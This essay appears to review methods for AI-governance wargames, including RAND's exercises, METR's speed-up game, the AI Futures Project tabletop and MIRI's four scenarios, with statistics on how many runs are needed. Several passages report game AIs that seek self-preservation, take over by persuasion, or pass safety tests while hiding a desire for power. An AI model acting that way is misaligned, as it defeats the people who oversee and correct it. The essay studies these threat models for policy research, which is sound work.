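In the second turn, all four groups wanted to strike back at the AI agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. All four also wanted backups for essential systems and a way to shut down particular machines without shutting down all of them. They thought a private channel to China on rogue AI would help if somebody set it up beforehand. One group pointed out that agents this widespread would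 probably have compromised the telephone network, so the calls that everyone's plans depended on might not go through. Two groups couldn't agree on what to ask of the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others expected that civilians would wreck equipment the response needed.

#### Viral Uplift and the economic games

RAND ran its Viral Uplift exercise ten times with 119 people, including senior officials and subject experts. In the scenario, the accidental release of a virus designed by AI causes a pandemic, and several governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about whether AI changes the biological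 threat fundamentally or only adds to it, and whether governments should restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. They also debated what should trigger retaliation and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

The newest report in the series, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma et al., 2026), covers 26 games about an economic crisis and about business and civil society, played between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly all of them, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very fast and overwhelm the existing safety net. The report concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government currently has.

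### Which of RAND's findings depend on the near date

The conflict between responses in Robot Insurgency would probably appear at any date when the United States and China are still rivals. It arises because the attacker is unknown and one of the suspects is also a necessary partner. A later date could shorten the argument, because a government with several more years might have learned to trace such attacks within hours.

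Viral Uplift's call for better surveillance also holds up fairly well if the assumed date is wrong. Early warning helps against natural outbreaks too, so it would be worth having even if AGI took another thirty years. But the better answer to the players' dispute about restricting models may change within a couple of years, because restriction is feasible while a handful of companies have the dangerous capability and much harder once anyone can download it.

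RAND's no-regret actions need some care because the players tested them against different attackers but not against different dates. Isolating a data centre takes hours if somebody has the authority, so it would be available at almost any date. Strengthening the power grid takes years, so in an exercise with no lead time it is advice to the people in office before the exercise begins, even though the players offered it as a response. Plans for neutralising robots would become more valuable at later dates if there are more robots by then.

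Many of the players said that current capabilities would be insufficient. That judgment depends almost entirely on the near date, since RAND had told them to assume roughly today's vulnerabilities. It is still useful as the opinion of experienced people about the government of 2025, but it is weaker evidence about how the government would do against agents like these, because the exercise gave the new AI to only one side. In every run some players argued that only AI could defend against such attacks, and a company able to build the attacking agents could presumably build defending ones. The conclusion that existing tools would be too slow in an economic crisis has the same weakness. A government with eight years' notice might have different tools, though it might also not have used the time to prepare.

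Two Moonshots depends on its date more than any of the others. Players who thought that whoever reached AGI first would keep the advantage wanted an aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. If AGI were five years away instead of 12 months, the government could follow them. Players also often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation to help American companies, but a new power station could probably contribute little within 12 months. Some suggested giving companies access to classified data, which could happen in time.

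Pooling runs raises a smaller problem, because RAND sets later games at later dates. If the economic games followed the series' usual rule, the first was set no earlier than April 2026 and the last as late as November 2027. Combining them averages over more than a year and a half of change in AI, during which what players thought of as "today" also changed. Pooling gives RAND more participants, but it can't attribute a finding to one date.

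### METR's game

In METR's game, only the players had the advanced AI. Kwa wanted to know how METR's own work would change. He thought that by late 2027 companies might release models so often that METR couldn't keep up without a lot of help from AI, and he didn't want to work out how to use that help at the last minute.

METR measures an AI system's time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, then finding the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. The AI in the game had a 200-hour horizon and an 80% chance of success at tasks that would take a person 40 hours, though it might finish or fail much sooner than a person would. These figures applied to tasks with a clear check for success. On other tasks, Kwa decided how well it had done. The AI wrote as well as a junior METR employee if given the background.

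The best real models in February 2026 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Kwa thought 200 hours, about 17 times as long, was roughly what to expect in 12 to 18 months. That is just over four doublings (2⁴ = 16), so he was assuming a doubling every three to four and a half months. With a doubling every seven months, the same AI would have been more than two years away. At a given growth rate, choosing either a capability or a date fixes the other, so the scenario sheet should state the rate. RAND had told its players to expect no significant technological change over an interval of the same length.

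A manager and two researchers played themselves, working on their actual tasks for that week. Each turn covered half a working day and took 15 minutes, 5 for a meeting and 10 for simulated work. Kwa facilitated, and the players recorded their own and their AI agents' actions hour by hour in a shared spreadsheet. They simulated two days in two hours, including the discussion afterwards.

#### The speed-up

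Most of those involved estimated that they had worked 3 to 5 times as fast as they would have with the AI of February 2026. Kwa turned the lower figure into a formula in which speed grows as a power of the time horizon,

speed-up = (ratio of horizons)^*k*.

A speed-up of 3 from a horizon 17 times as long gives *k* = ln 3 / ln 17 ≈ 0.39, the exponent Kwa reports. The upper estimate, a speed-up of 5, gives ln 5 / ln 17 ≈ 0.57. Each doubling of the horizon would then make the team between 31% and 48% faster. That range is wide enough to affect forecasts of AI progress that use the exponent.

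Kwa would also like to run a version with a 50-hour horizon to help METR plan its next few months. That horizon is about four times the real one, so the formula predicts a speed-up of 1.7 to 2.2 times. But the exponent adds no evidence of its own, because it comes from a single comparison and any curve through that point would fit equally well. The speed-up of 3 to 5 times is a guess by people who had imagined their AI's successes. Kwa warns that they may have been too optimistic about how much they would have finished, and he puts more weight on what the work felt like.

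The players had no time to develop ideas, because the agents could build a rough version of anything as soon as somebody thought of it. The players spent their days checking and understanding results. On the second day, one of them was fully occupied just following what his colleagues' agents had made. The agents could do perhaps 200 hours' worth of human work overnight, but only on tasks with a clear measure of success, so the players had to save up such tasks for the evening. Tom Cunningham, one of the players, felt like the head of a research laboratory who mostly reviews other people's output, and he suspected that junior staff would struggle to contribute.

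Kwa then sketched a future METR project that takes 42 days and includes about 8 hours of work by agents. Nearly all the remaining time goes to people reading, experiments running and outsiders replying.

#### What the frozen world isolates and distorts

METR's players kept their jobs, colleagues, email and February 2026 software. Only the AI they could use changed, so any difference from two ordinary days comes from that AI or from the players' optimism about it. If the whole world had advanced by 18 months, nobody could have told whether METR was faster because of its own agents or because everyone it deals with had also sped up.

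Freezing the rest of the world at February 2026 may create some of the game's bottlenecks. Kwa's 42-day project includes 14 days for an AI company to review the findings before METR publishes them. A company with equally good AI might need only 2 days, which would shorten the project to 30 days and make it 1.4 times as fast without any change in METR's own agents. Or the company might be so overwhelmed with reports that its review took a month. The game can't show which would happen, because it doesn't update the company along with METR's agents.

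The game also leaves out the problem that prompted it. Kwa was worried about a flood of new models, but his players were still evaluating the models of early 2026. If the number of models needing evaluation tripled over the same period, a team working 3 times as fast would only keep pace, and the newer models would probably be harder to evaluate. The game is decent evidence about where a small research team would get stuck, but weak evidence about whether METR would keep up. Kwa suggests variants, including one in which METR has had time to build proper tools for its agents.

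### What to put on the scenario sheet

RAND gave the AI to the attacker and METR gave it to the players, and in both cases that choice affected the results at least as much as the date did. The sheet should therefore state who has the AI, along with the conditions that come with the date. The entries below are for an invented exercise about a cabinet. The whole sheet should fit on one page, since players are unlikely to read a second.

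| Assumption | Example entry |
|---|---|
| What arrives, and how anyone can tell | AI that completes half of a named set of 200-hour software tasks, using its developer's own tools |
| Dates of the session, the story's opening and arrival | 15 January 2027, 3 January 2028 and 1 December 2028 |
| Why it arrives then | Progress continues at the rate of late 2026 and nobody slows it down |
| Who has it at first | One American company, for internal use only |
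| Who governs | An outgoing American administration whose successor has won the election |
| Which companies lead, and by how much | The leader is 6 months ahead of its nearest rival and 12 ahead of the best downloadable model |
| Who has the chips | The same countries as in January 2027, plus data centres already under construction |
| How secure the model is | A capable foreign government could steal it within three months |
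| What the public thinks | People worry about their jobs and haven't heard of this model |
| Everything else | As on the day of the session |

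## Varying actors, institutions and policies while the date is held

A designer with a finished scenario sheet can turn the exercise into a comparison by changing one entry and running it again. In the invented cabinet exercise, for example, one American company has the AI and an outgoing administration has to deal with it. The designer could tell half the groups that the president has the legal power to make the company stop using the model, and tell the other half that the president lacks it. The opening date, the rest of the briefing, the length of the turns and the facilitator stay the same. If the groups with the power do better, the designer has some reason to think the power helped.

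A change to an actor, institution or policy is often bigger than it looks. A "cautious and competent" government differs from an ordinary one in both its goals and its competence, and a better result could come from either. Designers can reduce the problem by confining the change to one paragraph of one player's briefing. They can also avoid telling players that another version exists, because people who know what the designer is testing tend to play toward the expected result.

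### Random assignment and paired runs

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) gave 48 teams the same crisis between the United States and China, set in 2026. The 214 players had academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds. The study randomly assigned each team an AI-enabled weapon with high or low accuracy and a crew with a lot of training or little. Every team then learned that the weapon hadn't performed as intended and had to respond to a China that was randomly assigned to want either escalation or the status quo.

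That makes eight combinations, with only about six teams in each. But the researchers can compare the 24 or so teams that faced an escalating China with the 24 or so that didn't, since chance spreads the other conditions fairly evenly across both groups. Few governance exercises have close to 48 teams. This one had only two moves, and the teams chose from a set list of actions, which makes their answers easy to compare but leaves little room for plans the designers hadn't thought of.

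When fewer people are available, a designer can have the same players try both versions. *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) tested RAID, a program that predicts what an enemy will do in urban combat, by having each commander play one game with RAID and one with a staff of four human experts. An unusually good commander then improves the results of both versions equally.

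The drawback is that players remember the first game. The RAID experiments had a separate team to protect the integrity of the pairs, and the experimenters still discarded a few as contaminated. In an AI exercise, players who have already lost a model's weights to China will guard them better next time, whatever the rules are. Half the pairs should therefore start with one version and half with the other. Pairing works best for exercises that don't depend on a surprise.

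### Bartels's four kinds of policy game

Elizabeth Bartels, co-director of RAND's Center for Gaming, distinguished four kinds of game that can inform policy. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) summarises them. The claims in the last column are invented examples.

| Kind of game | Purpose | A claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| System exploration | To draw out experts' ideas of a problem and how it may develop | These experts expect the theft of a model to start a race |
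| Alternative conditions | To see how different conditions affect decisions | Groups with a hotline to Beijing shared information sooner |
| Innovation | To find options that break with the status quo | One group came up with a plan that nobody had written down |
| Evaluation | To judge players' actions against a standard | Three groups in five failed to warn the hospitals |

Only a game of alternative conditions supports a claim that one actor or policy does better than another, but people easily make such claims from other kinds of game. RAND's Day After exercises are mostly system exploration, with some innovation when players go back to the day before. If every group in such an exercise asks for a hotline, that is good evidence that experienced people want one, but no group has played with a hotline in place and compared the result.

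How much to change between runs also depends on the kind of game. Bartels writes that when games have produced new military ideas, as those at the US Naval War College did between the world wars, the ideas came from playing many times with different set-ups, roles and rules. In the cases she cites, this took decades, and researchers studied each round of games before planning more. A designer looking for ideas should therefore change a lot between runs, while one making a comparison should change as little as possible, so a short series can't do both well.

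A game's question matters as much as its format. According to War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, broad questions tend to produce subjects for later analysis, while focused ones produce more specific hypotheses. Those hypotheses still need testing, so even a well-focused game may only be a first step.

### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has developed and run more than 30 iterations of its tabletop exercise, according to its *About Us* page. The exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. Past players include congressional staff, journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

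The original version starts in April 2027. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that does the programming for AI research better and faster than the best human engineers. China is close behind and has stolen the model's weights, so it can run its own copy. Research is speeding up in both countries.

The designers chose this moment because it was the last one in their scenario that felt even close to a robust prediction. They thought governments probably wouldn't intervene in a major way before somebody automated research engineering, and that no company's security would soon be good enough to stop China. After this point, they expected major governments to consider extreme moves, which are much harder to predict.

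Starting play after China has stolen the model weights makes sense if the aim is to explore what governments might do next, but it rules out every policy that would have had to start earlier. Players can't prevent the theft by improving security at the leading company, and a licensing agency that takes five years to set up would come too late. The theft also guarantees a close race at the start, so a finding that these games tend to produce close races partly reflects the briefing.

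In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes an afternoon simulation with about a dozen people. One played the American president, another played the chief of staff, and one man represented the entire AI safety community. Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which the AI became more capable at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. A member of the team that wrote the forecast facilitated.

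Before the game, Adler rolled dice to decide the values of the AI he would play. The result was an AI that wasn't evil but had to put its own preservation ahead of what was right for humanity. He points out that a real superintelligence would probably have had better plans than his. This limitation affects every run, but it may matter more in some variants, for instance if a pause works only because the person playing the AI can't think of a way round it.

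Most runs end with somebody developing superintelligence. Sometimes governments fail to pay attention and the leading company gains power, with an AI that may or may not follow human intentions. Cyberattacks occur in every run. China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have reached a third world war.

Dice are a good way to represent uncertainty about an AI's values, but they add noise to any comparison between variants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humans keep control in 90% of games with a well-intentioned AI and 30% of games with a hostile one, and that the dice make each equally likely. If two variants are equally good and the designer rolls separately for each, they will produce opposite results 48% of the time. If the designer rolls once and uses the same AI in both, that falls to 30%. Sharing the roll takes no extra work, but the designer then needs to run several pairs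 of games to cover the different values an AI might have.

### Plan A and Optimal China

Thomas Kwa, who designed METR's game, has played two variants of the exercise. In the first, which resembled "Plan A" from *AI 2040*, the American government was much more worried about AI and much more competent than the players expected the real one to be, and it led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. In the second, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it would not accept a risk of human extinction or American dominance in AI. Everyone else on the human side acted roughly as the group expected their real counterparts to.

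Humans won the Plan A game easily because they managed to pause. In Optimal China, the AIs won just as easily.

Kwa attributes this mostly to bargaining power. The United States has more computing power and more influence abroad. If talks fail, it can still win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover. China would probably lose the race, so it will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. In the Plan A game, it couldn't persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. When China is the one proposing the pause, it has nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that don't care about the risk of takeover.

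A small calculation shows how far this depends on American beliefs. Suppose the American government values a future it controls at 100, an even split with China at 50 and an AI takeover at 0. Suppose also that a pause removes the risk of takeover, and that the United States wins any race that doesn't end in one. If the government believes that racing carries a takeover risk of *r*, it will accept an even split only if

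50 > 100(1 − *r*),

which means that *r* has to be above one half. A government that puts the risk at 15% will turn the offer down. China, which expects little from racing, will sign at almost any value of *r*. So the country in the lead has a veto, and only Plan A gives that country a worried government.

But the start date could also explain the result. Play began about nine months before superintelligence, and Kwa thought this left China very little time to act. (The original version starts in April, about eight months before the end of 2027, by which time *AI 2027* has superhuman AI.) If each round covers three months, China gets three turns. The American government in Plan A can begin with chips and companies already under its control, while China has to close a gap in computing power, and chip factories take years to build. So a late start hurts China's plan far more than America's,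 even if both games open on the same day.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought China could have played more aggressively by pushing for a deal early on. If he is right, the result depended partly on who played China.

To separate these explanations, a designer could replay Optimal China starting three years before superintelligence, then again starting nine months before it with a bolder Chinese team. If China failed even with three years, its weak bargaining position would look like the main problem. If it succeeded, the late start was probably a major reason for the original failure. The longer game wouldn't be a perfect test, because the United States could use the time to extend its lead, or an accident could make the US government more worried. So far, one worried Chinese government has failed to stop the race with about nine months left, which doesn't show that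 China can't lead a pause.

The AIs in the two games may also have differed. The person playing the AI draws its goals from a range that includes aligned and misaligned ones, and in Optimal China this produced a strongly power-seeking AI with some ethical constraints. A friendlier AI in the other game would have helped the humans whichever country led the pause. Outsiders can't compare the two groups of players either, because the Chatham House Rule keeps their identities private.

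A single game can still be useful when it produces an argument that people can check without replaying the game. In Optimal China, missile strikes destroyed much of the world's computing power, which made Taiwan's chip factories more important because their output was now larger relative to the remaining stock. If Taiwan adds 3% to the world's stock of chips each month and strikes destroy two thirds of that stock, the same output adds 9%. The companies' safety tests also missed the AI's desire for power, because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour that this AI would have avoided anyway. A real company can check its own tests for the same gap, regardless of who won the game.

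The Hoover Institution, which is building an open archive of wargame data, takes a similar view of games in general. It values them mainly for explaining the choices that lead to an outcome and recommends looking for patterns across many games.

### How little a few runs prove

If humans have an even chance of winning in either variant, the choice of variant makes no difference, and one run of each will give opposite results half the time. Humans will then win in Plan A and lose in Optimal China in a quarter of all pairs, so Kwa's result wouldn't be surprising.

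We can learn more from a single run if we know how ordinary runs tend to end. Suppose humans keep control in 20% of ordinary runs, and that a worried American government would either change nothing or raise this to 80%. If humans keep control in one run with such a government, someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely should now favour the second by 4 to 1, because it makes that result four times as likely. These figures are invented because the AI Futures Project describes its endings as happening "sometimes" or "in a few cases". The project has run the game more than 30 times, so it could probably publish a rough count, though it would have to separate games played under different rules.

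Fisher's exact test gives a standard way to judge a small set of runs. Suppose a designer runs each variant *n* times, and humans win every run of one and lose every run of the other. If the variant made no difference, every way of distributing the *n* victories among the 2*n* runs would be equally likely. Only two of those ways put all the victories on one side, so the two-sided *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided by luck, is

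*p* = 2 / C(2*n*, *n*),

where C(2*n*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* runs out of 2*n*.

| Runs of each variant | *p* if the results are wholly opposite |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.008 |

To meet the conventional threshold of *p* below 0.05, a designer needs at least four runs of each variant, and with only four, every run has to come out as predicted. If Predd and colleagues had divided their six runs of Two Moonshots between two versions of the American government, even a complete difference in outcomes between the versions wouldn't have met that standard. Smith and colleagues, with four runs of Robot Insurgency, would have fallen further short. Neither team was trying to compare variants, and repeating a single scenario is a reasonable way to see how much groups of players differ.

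Real differences between policies seldom produce a perfect split, in which every run of one policy succeeds and every run of the other fails. If one policy succeeds 75% of the time and the other 25%, which would be an enormous effect for a policy, four runs of each will split perfectly only about 10% of the time (0.75⁸). A designer who stops at four will usually miss the effect. Ten runs of each would be much better, but 8 successes against 3 would still give a *p*-value of 0.07.

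Four runs each of two variants of the AI Futures exercise would take between 256 and 448 person-hours, not counting preparation, and ten of each would take up to 1,120. *Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans* (2024) calculated in advance that it would need 10 games of each type to detect differences between the types. It also lost 14 of its 111 human participants, who disconnected or didn't join in, so it is sensible to recruit a few spares.

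A designer who can run a game only two or three times can record more than who won, such as which side proposed a deal, in which turn, and why the other side refused. But if the designer records a dozen outcomes, several will differ between any two games by chance. The designer should therefore decide which outcome matters before the first run, and treat any other finding as an idea to test later.

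### Beliefs that players and facilitators share

More runs reduce the effect of luck, but they can't correct a mistaken opinion that all the players share. In Kwa's games, most players acted as the group expected real companies and governments to act. If all the players expect companies to race, the companies will race in every run, and thirty runs will teach them very little more than ten.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If the results of *n* runs are correlated with one another by *ρ*, they carry about as much information as

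*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent runs. With 30 runs and a correlation of 0.2, that comes to 4.4. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI exercises, and 0.2 may be too high or too low, but players from a small professional community who read the same forecasts probably aren't independent.

A shared belief distorts a comparison between two variants less if it affects both equally. If the players exaggerate the danger of cyberattacks in both variants, the difference between the results may still be about right. A belief about the thing that varies distorts the comparison more. If the players and facilitator already think an American-led pause would work and a Chinese-led one wouldn't, their games will tend to produce those results.

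The facilitator has particular influence because they rule on whether inspectors catch a secret data centre or whether an AI persuades a minister. Kwa noticed that AIs in these games could take over largely by persuasion, even before they were superhuman at it, and he isn't sure that real AIs would be so persuasive. A ruling on persuasion could therefore decide the game. The AI Futures Project also recommends Plan A, so when one of its members facilitates a game about a pause, the person ruling on whether the plan succeeds already thinks it could.

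If one facilitator runs every game, differences between facilitators can't be mistaken for differences between variants, but that person's opinions affect all the results. If two facilitators are available, each should run both variants, and ideally they should disagree about which will do better. They can write down their predictions beforehand, along with rules for the most important decisions. The result is much more convincing if the policy also does better in games run by the facilitator who doubted it.

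Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, adapted the exercise for the animal movement. In its *AGI × Animals Wargame*, 19 of the movement's leaders met in Warsaw in September 2025 to play governments, AI companies, meat producers, campaigners and funders in a scenario starting in January 2029. The US government banned cultivated meat in the first round, which held back the industry there for the rest of the game. Campaigners organised a successful strike by vegan employees at an AI company, but when AGI arrived the company no longer needed them and the government ordered it to fire them.

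The game still ended with the United States and China heading for war, as an earlier version of the animal game had. This could mean that rivalry between the two countries dominates whatever the date and whoever is playing, but the game is a weaker check on that than one designed by people who had never seen the original. Sentient Futures had first played the original exercise as written, the AI Futures Project had advised on the early design, and the new game kept the race between the two countries. Sentient Futures says it would now force more of the players' actions to be about animals.

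Language models can play far more games than people can. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) specifies 3,840 games about the sovereignty of Greenland, covering eight models, three languages and four ways of framing the problem. The model playing Russia is instructed to behave either realistically or as a spoiler, and each combination gets 20 repetitions. This is a much cleaner design than anything in AI governance exercises with human players. But 20 games by one model are a bit like 20 games by one person who forgets each one, so they mainly show how consistently that model behaves. Using eight models helps somewhat, but officials may behave differently from all eight.

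### Comparing written scenarios

The same problem is worse in a written scenario, where one group decides what every actor does. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people for *AI 2027*, so its two endings reflect more than their own ideas. But they added the second ending to show a more hopeful outcome, so they knew how it had to end before they worked out the events leading there.

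The two endings diverge at a decision about Agent-4, the American company's most advanced AI, which may be misaligned. The company may lose control of Agent-4 if it keeps using it, but if it shuts Agent-4 down, it gives up its two-month lead over a Chinese competitor. The hopeful ending also depends on the assumption that Agent-4 is brilliant at AI research but not good enough at company politics to stop people from restraining it. If it were good enough, the story would probably rejoin the branch in which the company keeps racing. So although the two branches share a date and nearly all their history, they differ in how easily people can restrain the AI as well as in what the company decides.

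AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* keeps events in 2027 but gives several rival companies AIs with different goals. This change of actors is useful, but the scenario also has its own companies, accidents and laws, so a difference in outcome from *AI 2027* could have many causes.

#### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* suggests a more modest use for written scenarios: testing a policy proposal by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writers ask at each step what happens next. They also ask whether everyone in the story has already done whatever best serves their own interests, and if someone hasn't, they need to explain why. If they can't write a believable story, that is a warning about the policy.

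The project tested legal liability for AI companies this way, using the dilemma over Agent-4. By then, liability might have prevented some risky public releases, but it doesn't settle whether the company should keep using a possibly misaligned AI while China is two months behind. The project admits that someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI could reasonably reject that scenario. In a different scenario, courts might have time to make companies pay for the harm they cause, and liability would look much better.

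The method also exposed a mistake in the project's planning. The writers wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. They then realised that neither country could easily check that the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist, so they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. In a game that starts once the coder exists, the players would have discovered the gap too late to fill it.

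The project warns that writing out a story may make people more confident while they remain confused about the parts they skipped, and that they may rate an event as more likely simply because they can picture it. It says attachment to one scenario may be the biggest risk, and recommends policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds. Among other questions, it suggests asking what happens if timelines are longer and China has time to build its own chip supply chain, which is close to the doubt about Optimal China.

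Tabletop exercises can help with the question about everyone's interests, since each player looks after the interests of one role. This works only to the extent that real leaders follow their incentives. A commenter on the post objected that leaders often act on ego or whim, and that a public insult could change American AI policy without changing the country's interests. A designer could test that by making one leader proud and easily offended while keeping everything else the same.

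The project had promised a scenario and a policy playbook showing how the US government should act. The scenario, *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments hadn't acted. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the central recommendation as a verified slowdown by the two countries, with companies in several countries developing AI slowly. One reader replied that the scenario leaves out the possibility that the US government takes over the AI companies. A takeover would make a good variant to play, since it changes one institution and could start from the same day.

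#### Four scenarios from a team at MIRI

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rates each for four dangers. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the ability to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use it. In the "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. "Light-Touch" leaves development to companies with limited regulation. Under "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold one another back by threatening to attack rival projects.

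| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the team's judgments and don't necessarily represent MIRI as a whole. The team expects near-term superintelligence to cause human extinction by default and openly favours the halt. A designer can treat the ratings as 16 predictions to challenge. For example, a group that doubts the "high" risk of war under a national project could play that scenario several times with people who know how governments behave in the months before a war.

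Comparing all four in one series would be much harder. They differ in who develops AI, how fast, under what law and with how much cooperation, so if one did best, players couldn't tell which feature was responsible. They also take different amounts of time to set up. Light-Touch needs no preparation because it is close to the present arrangement, while an Off Switch needs treaties, monitoring and control over chips. If a game opens nine months before superintelligence, the designer has to either ask players to build an Off Switch in three turns or give them a finished one. Giving them a finished one leaves out the difficulty of setting it up, which the team lists as one of its main drawbacks.

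Varying one condition within a scenario would be easier. The team thinks that the threat of sabotage keeps the peace only if security at AI projects is strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival governments to see what is happening and interfere. A designer could keep the date, the countries and their aims the same and change only how strong the security is. If stronger security made the Chinese team attack earlier, for fear of losing its chance, that would be a specific result other groups could try to repeat.

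## Handling policies that would delay or hasten arrival

Many of the policies that players most want to try would change when AGI arrives. A treaty to pause development would delay it, and controls on chip exports might too, while a race between two governments would bring it forward. Nationalising the leading company could do either, depending on the government's aims. People who work on AI policy call deliberate delay "pacing". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for moderating when developers in one country, or in all of them, build AI above a specified level of capability.

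If the date can't move, the exercise misrepresents both kinds of policy. Players who negotiate a pause use up turns and goodwill but gain no time, so pausing looks useless. Players who subsidise new data centres seem to do no harm, because everybody else still has as long to prepare. A fixed date also hides the downsides of a pause, such as delayed medical advances or the loss of the pausing country's lead.

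### Three ways to treat the date

A designer can hold the date fixed whatever players do. This is easy in a short crisis exercise. In a game that covers several years, the facilitator has to explain why a successful pause did not delay AGI. They could say that research went faster than expected, so AGI came on the same day. But then groups that paused and groups that raced would face different technology, which spoils the comparison that the fixed date was supposed to protect.

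A fixed date does less damage when a policy doesn't need extra time to work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. New capabilities arrive on the same dates as before if the computing power for extra safety research comes from customers, but later if it comes from capability research. In the baseline case, moving computing power from customers to safety research, more heavily at the start, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is lower to begin with. That is within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research. The model is very simplified, but it suggests that designers can study a good deal of safety policy without moving the date.

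With a default date, AGI arrives on the stated day unless players do something that would change it. Some forecasts already take this form, such as that of Lifland and colleagues, who expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows it down by much. The facilitator keeps a table of how many months each kind of action adds or removes, so players can delay arrival by pausing or hasten it by racing. The weakness of this design is that the table builds in the designer's opinions. If it says that an export ban delays AGI by twelve months, players will find that export bans work well, but they will have learned only what the designer thinks. The designer should settle the table before the first run and keep it from the players, who should get only the uncertain estimates that a real government would have.

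Comparing groups also gets harder, because groups with different policies face AGI in different years. The facilitator should record both how long each group had to prepare and how well it coped. Otherwise, a less capable government could look wiser than a more capable one just because its policies gained it two extra years.

The designer can also fix only the starting conditions and let the technology develop in play, which makes the arrival date a result of the game. This suits questions about races, since the date depends on how much the players invest in research and how much they interfere with one another's. The rules for how much research each advance takes still reflect the designer's opinion about timing, but readers are less likely to notice it there.

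### Counting the months

How much the choice of design matters depends on how long a policy takes to set up. Let *n* be the number of months a measure needs, *L* the lead time and *d* the delay that players win. The measure is ready when AGI arrives only if

*n* ≤ *L* + *d*.

Suppose AGI is nine months away when the game opens, and a system for verifying that countries are keeping to a pause takes 24 months to build. Players must delay AGI by at least 24 − 9 = 15 months to finish the system in time. If the rules fix the delay, *d*, at zero, no team can do this, however well it plays. A report that verification failed in every run would be accurate, but the rules would have guaranteed that result before play began.

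The inequality also shows what players lose by hastening arrival. If a subsidy brings AGI forward by three months, *d* is −3 and the players have six months instead of nine. A measure that takes eight months would have been ready in time without the subsidy, but is too late with it.

Fifteen months is a lot to win when only nine remain. If players cut progress to a fraction *s* of its normal speed after *m* months, the remaining 9 − *m* months of work will take (9 − *m*)/*s* months. To put arrival in month 24, they need

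*s* = (9 − *m*) / (24 − *m*).

| Slowdown begins | Speed, compared with normal, that puts arrival in month 24 |
|---|---|
| At once | 38% |
| After 3 months | 29% |
| After 6 months | 17% |
| After 8 months | 6% |

A team that spends two three-month turns negotiating therefore has to cut progress by five sixths. The formula also assumes that the slowdown keeps its full strength, but real companies would look for ways around it.

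Players may also need the verification system to enforce the slowdown that gives them time to build it. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every kind of slowdown short of shutting off the chips requires auditors who can check how companies use their computing power. Without them, a company could continue forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. Players might start with a cruder system of company reports and visiting auditors. If this takes six months to arrange, it will be in place three months before AGI is due, and players can use it to enforce a slowdown to 17% while they finish the full system. A game with a movable date can show whether a group thinks of this and whether the other teams trust the cruder system enough to sign.

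The delay is also limited by how soon the next developer would reach AGI. Dario Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. If the American companies stop and China continues at the same speed, *d* can't be more than about 12, and players have 21 months at most. China would probably slow down somewhat too, because, as Lifland and colleagues point out, Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried about the race because the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, although Parrack also considers the objection that export controls might fail. A designer who lets the date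 move therefore needs a separate date for each leading developer and a rule for how much slowing one developer slows the others.

Jurkovic uses much the same inequality. He takes *L* to be about a year and tells most people to work on increasing *d*. He also wants outside organisations to start measuring how companies use computing power and how far AI has automated research, because a pause would need those measurements.

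### Intelligence Rising

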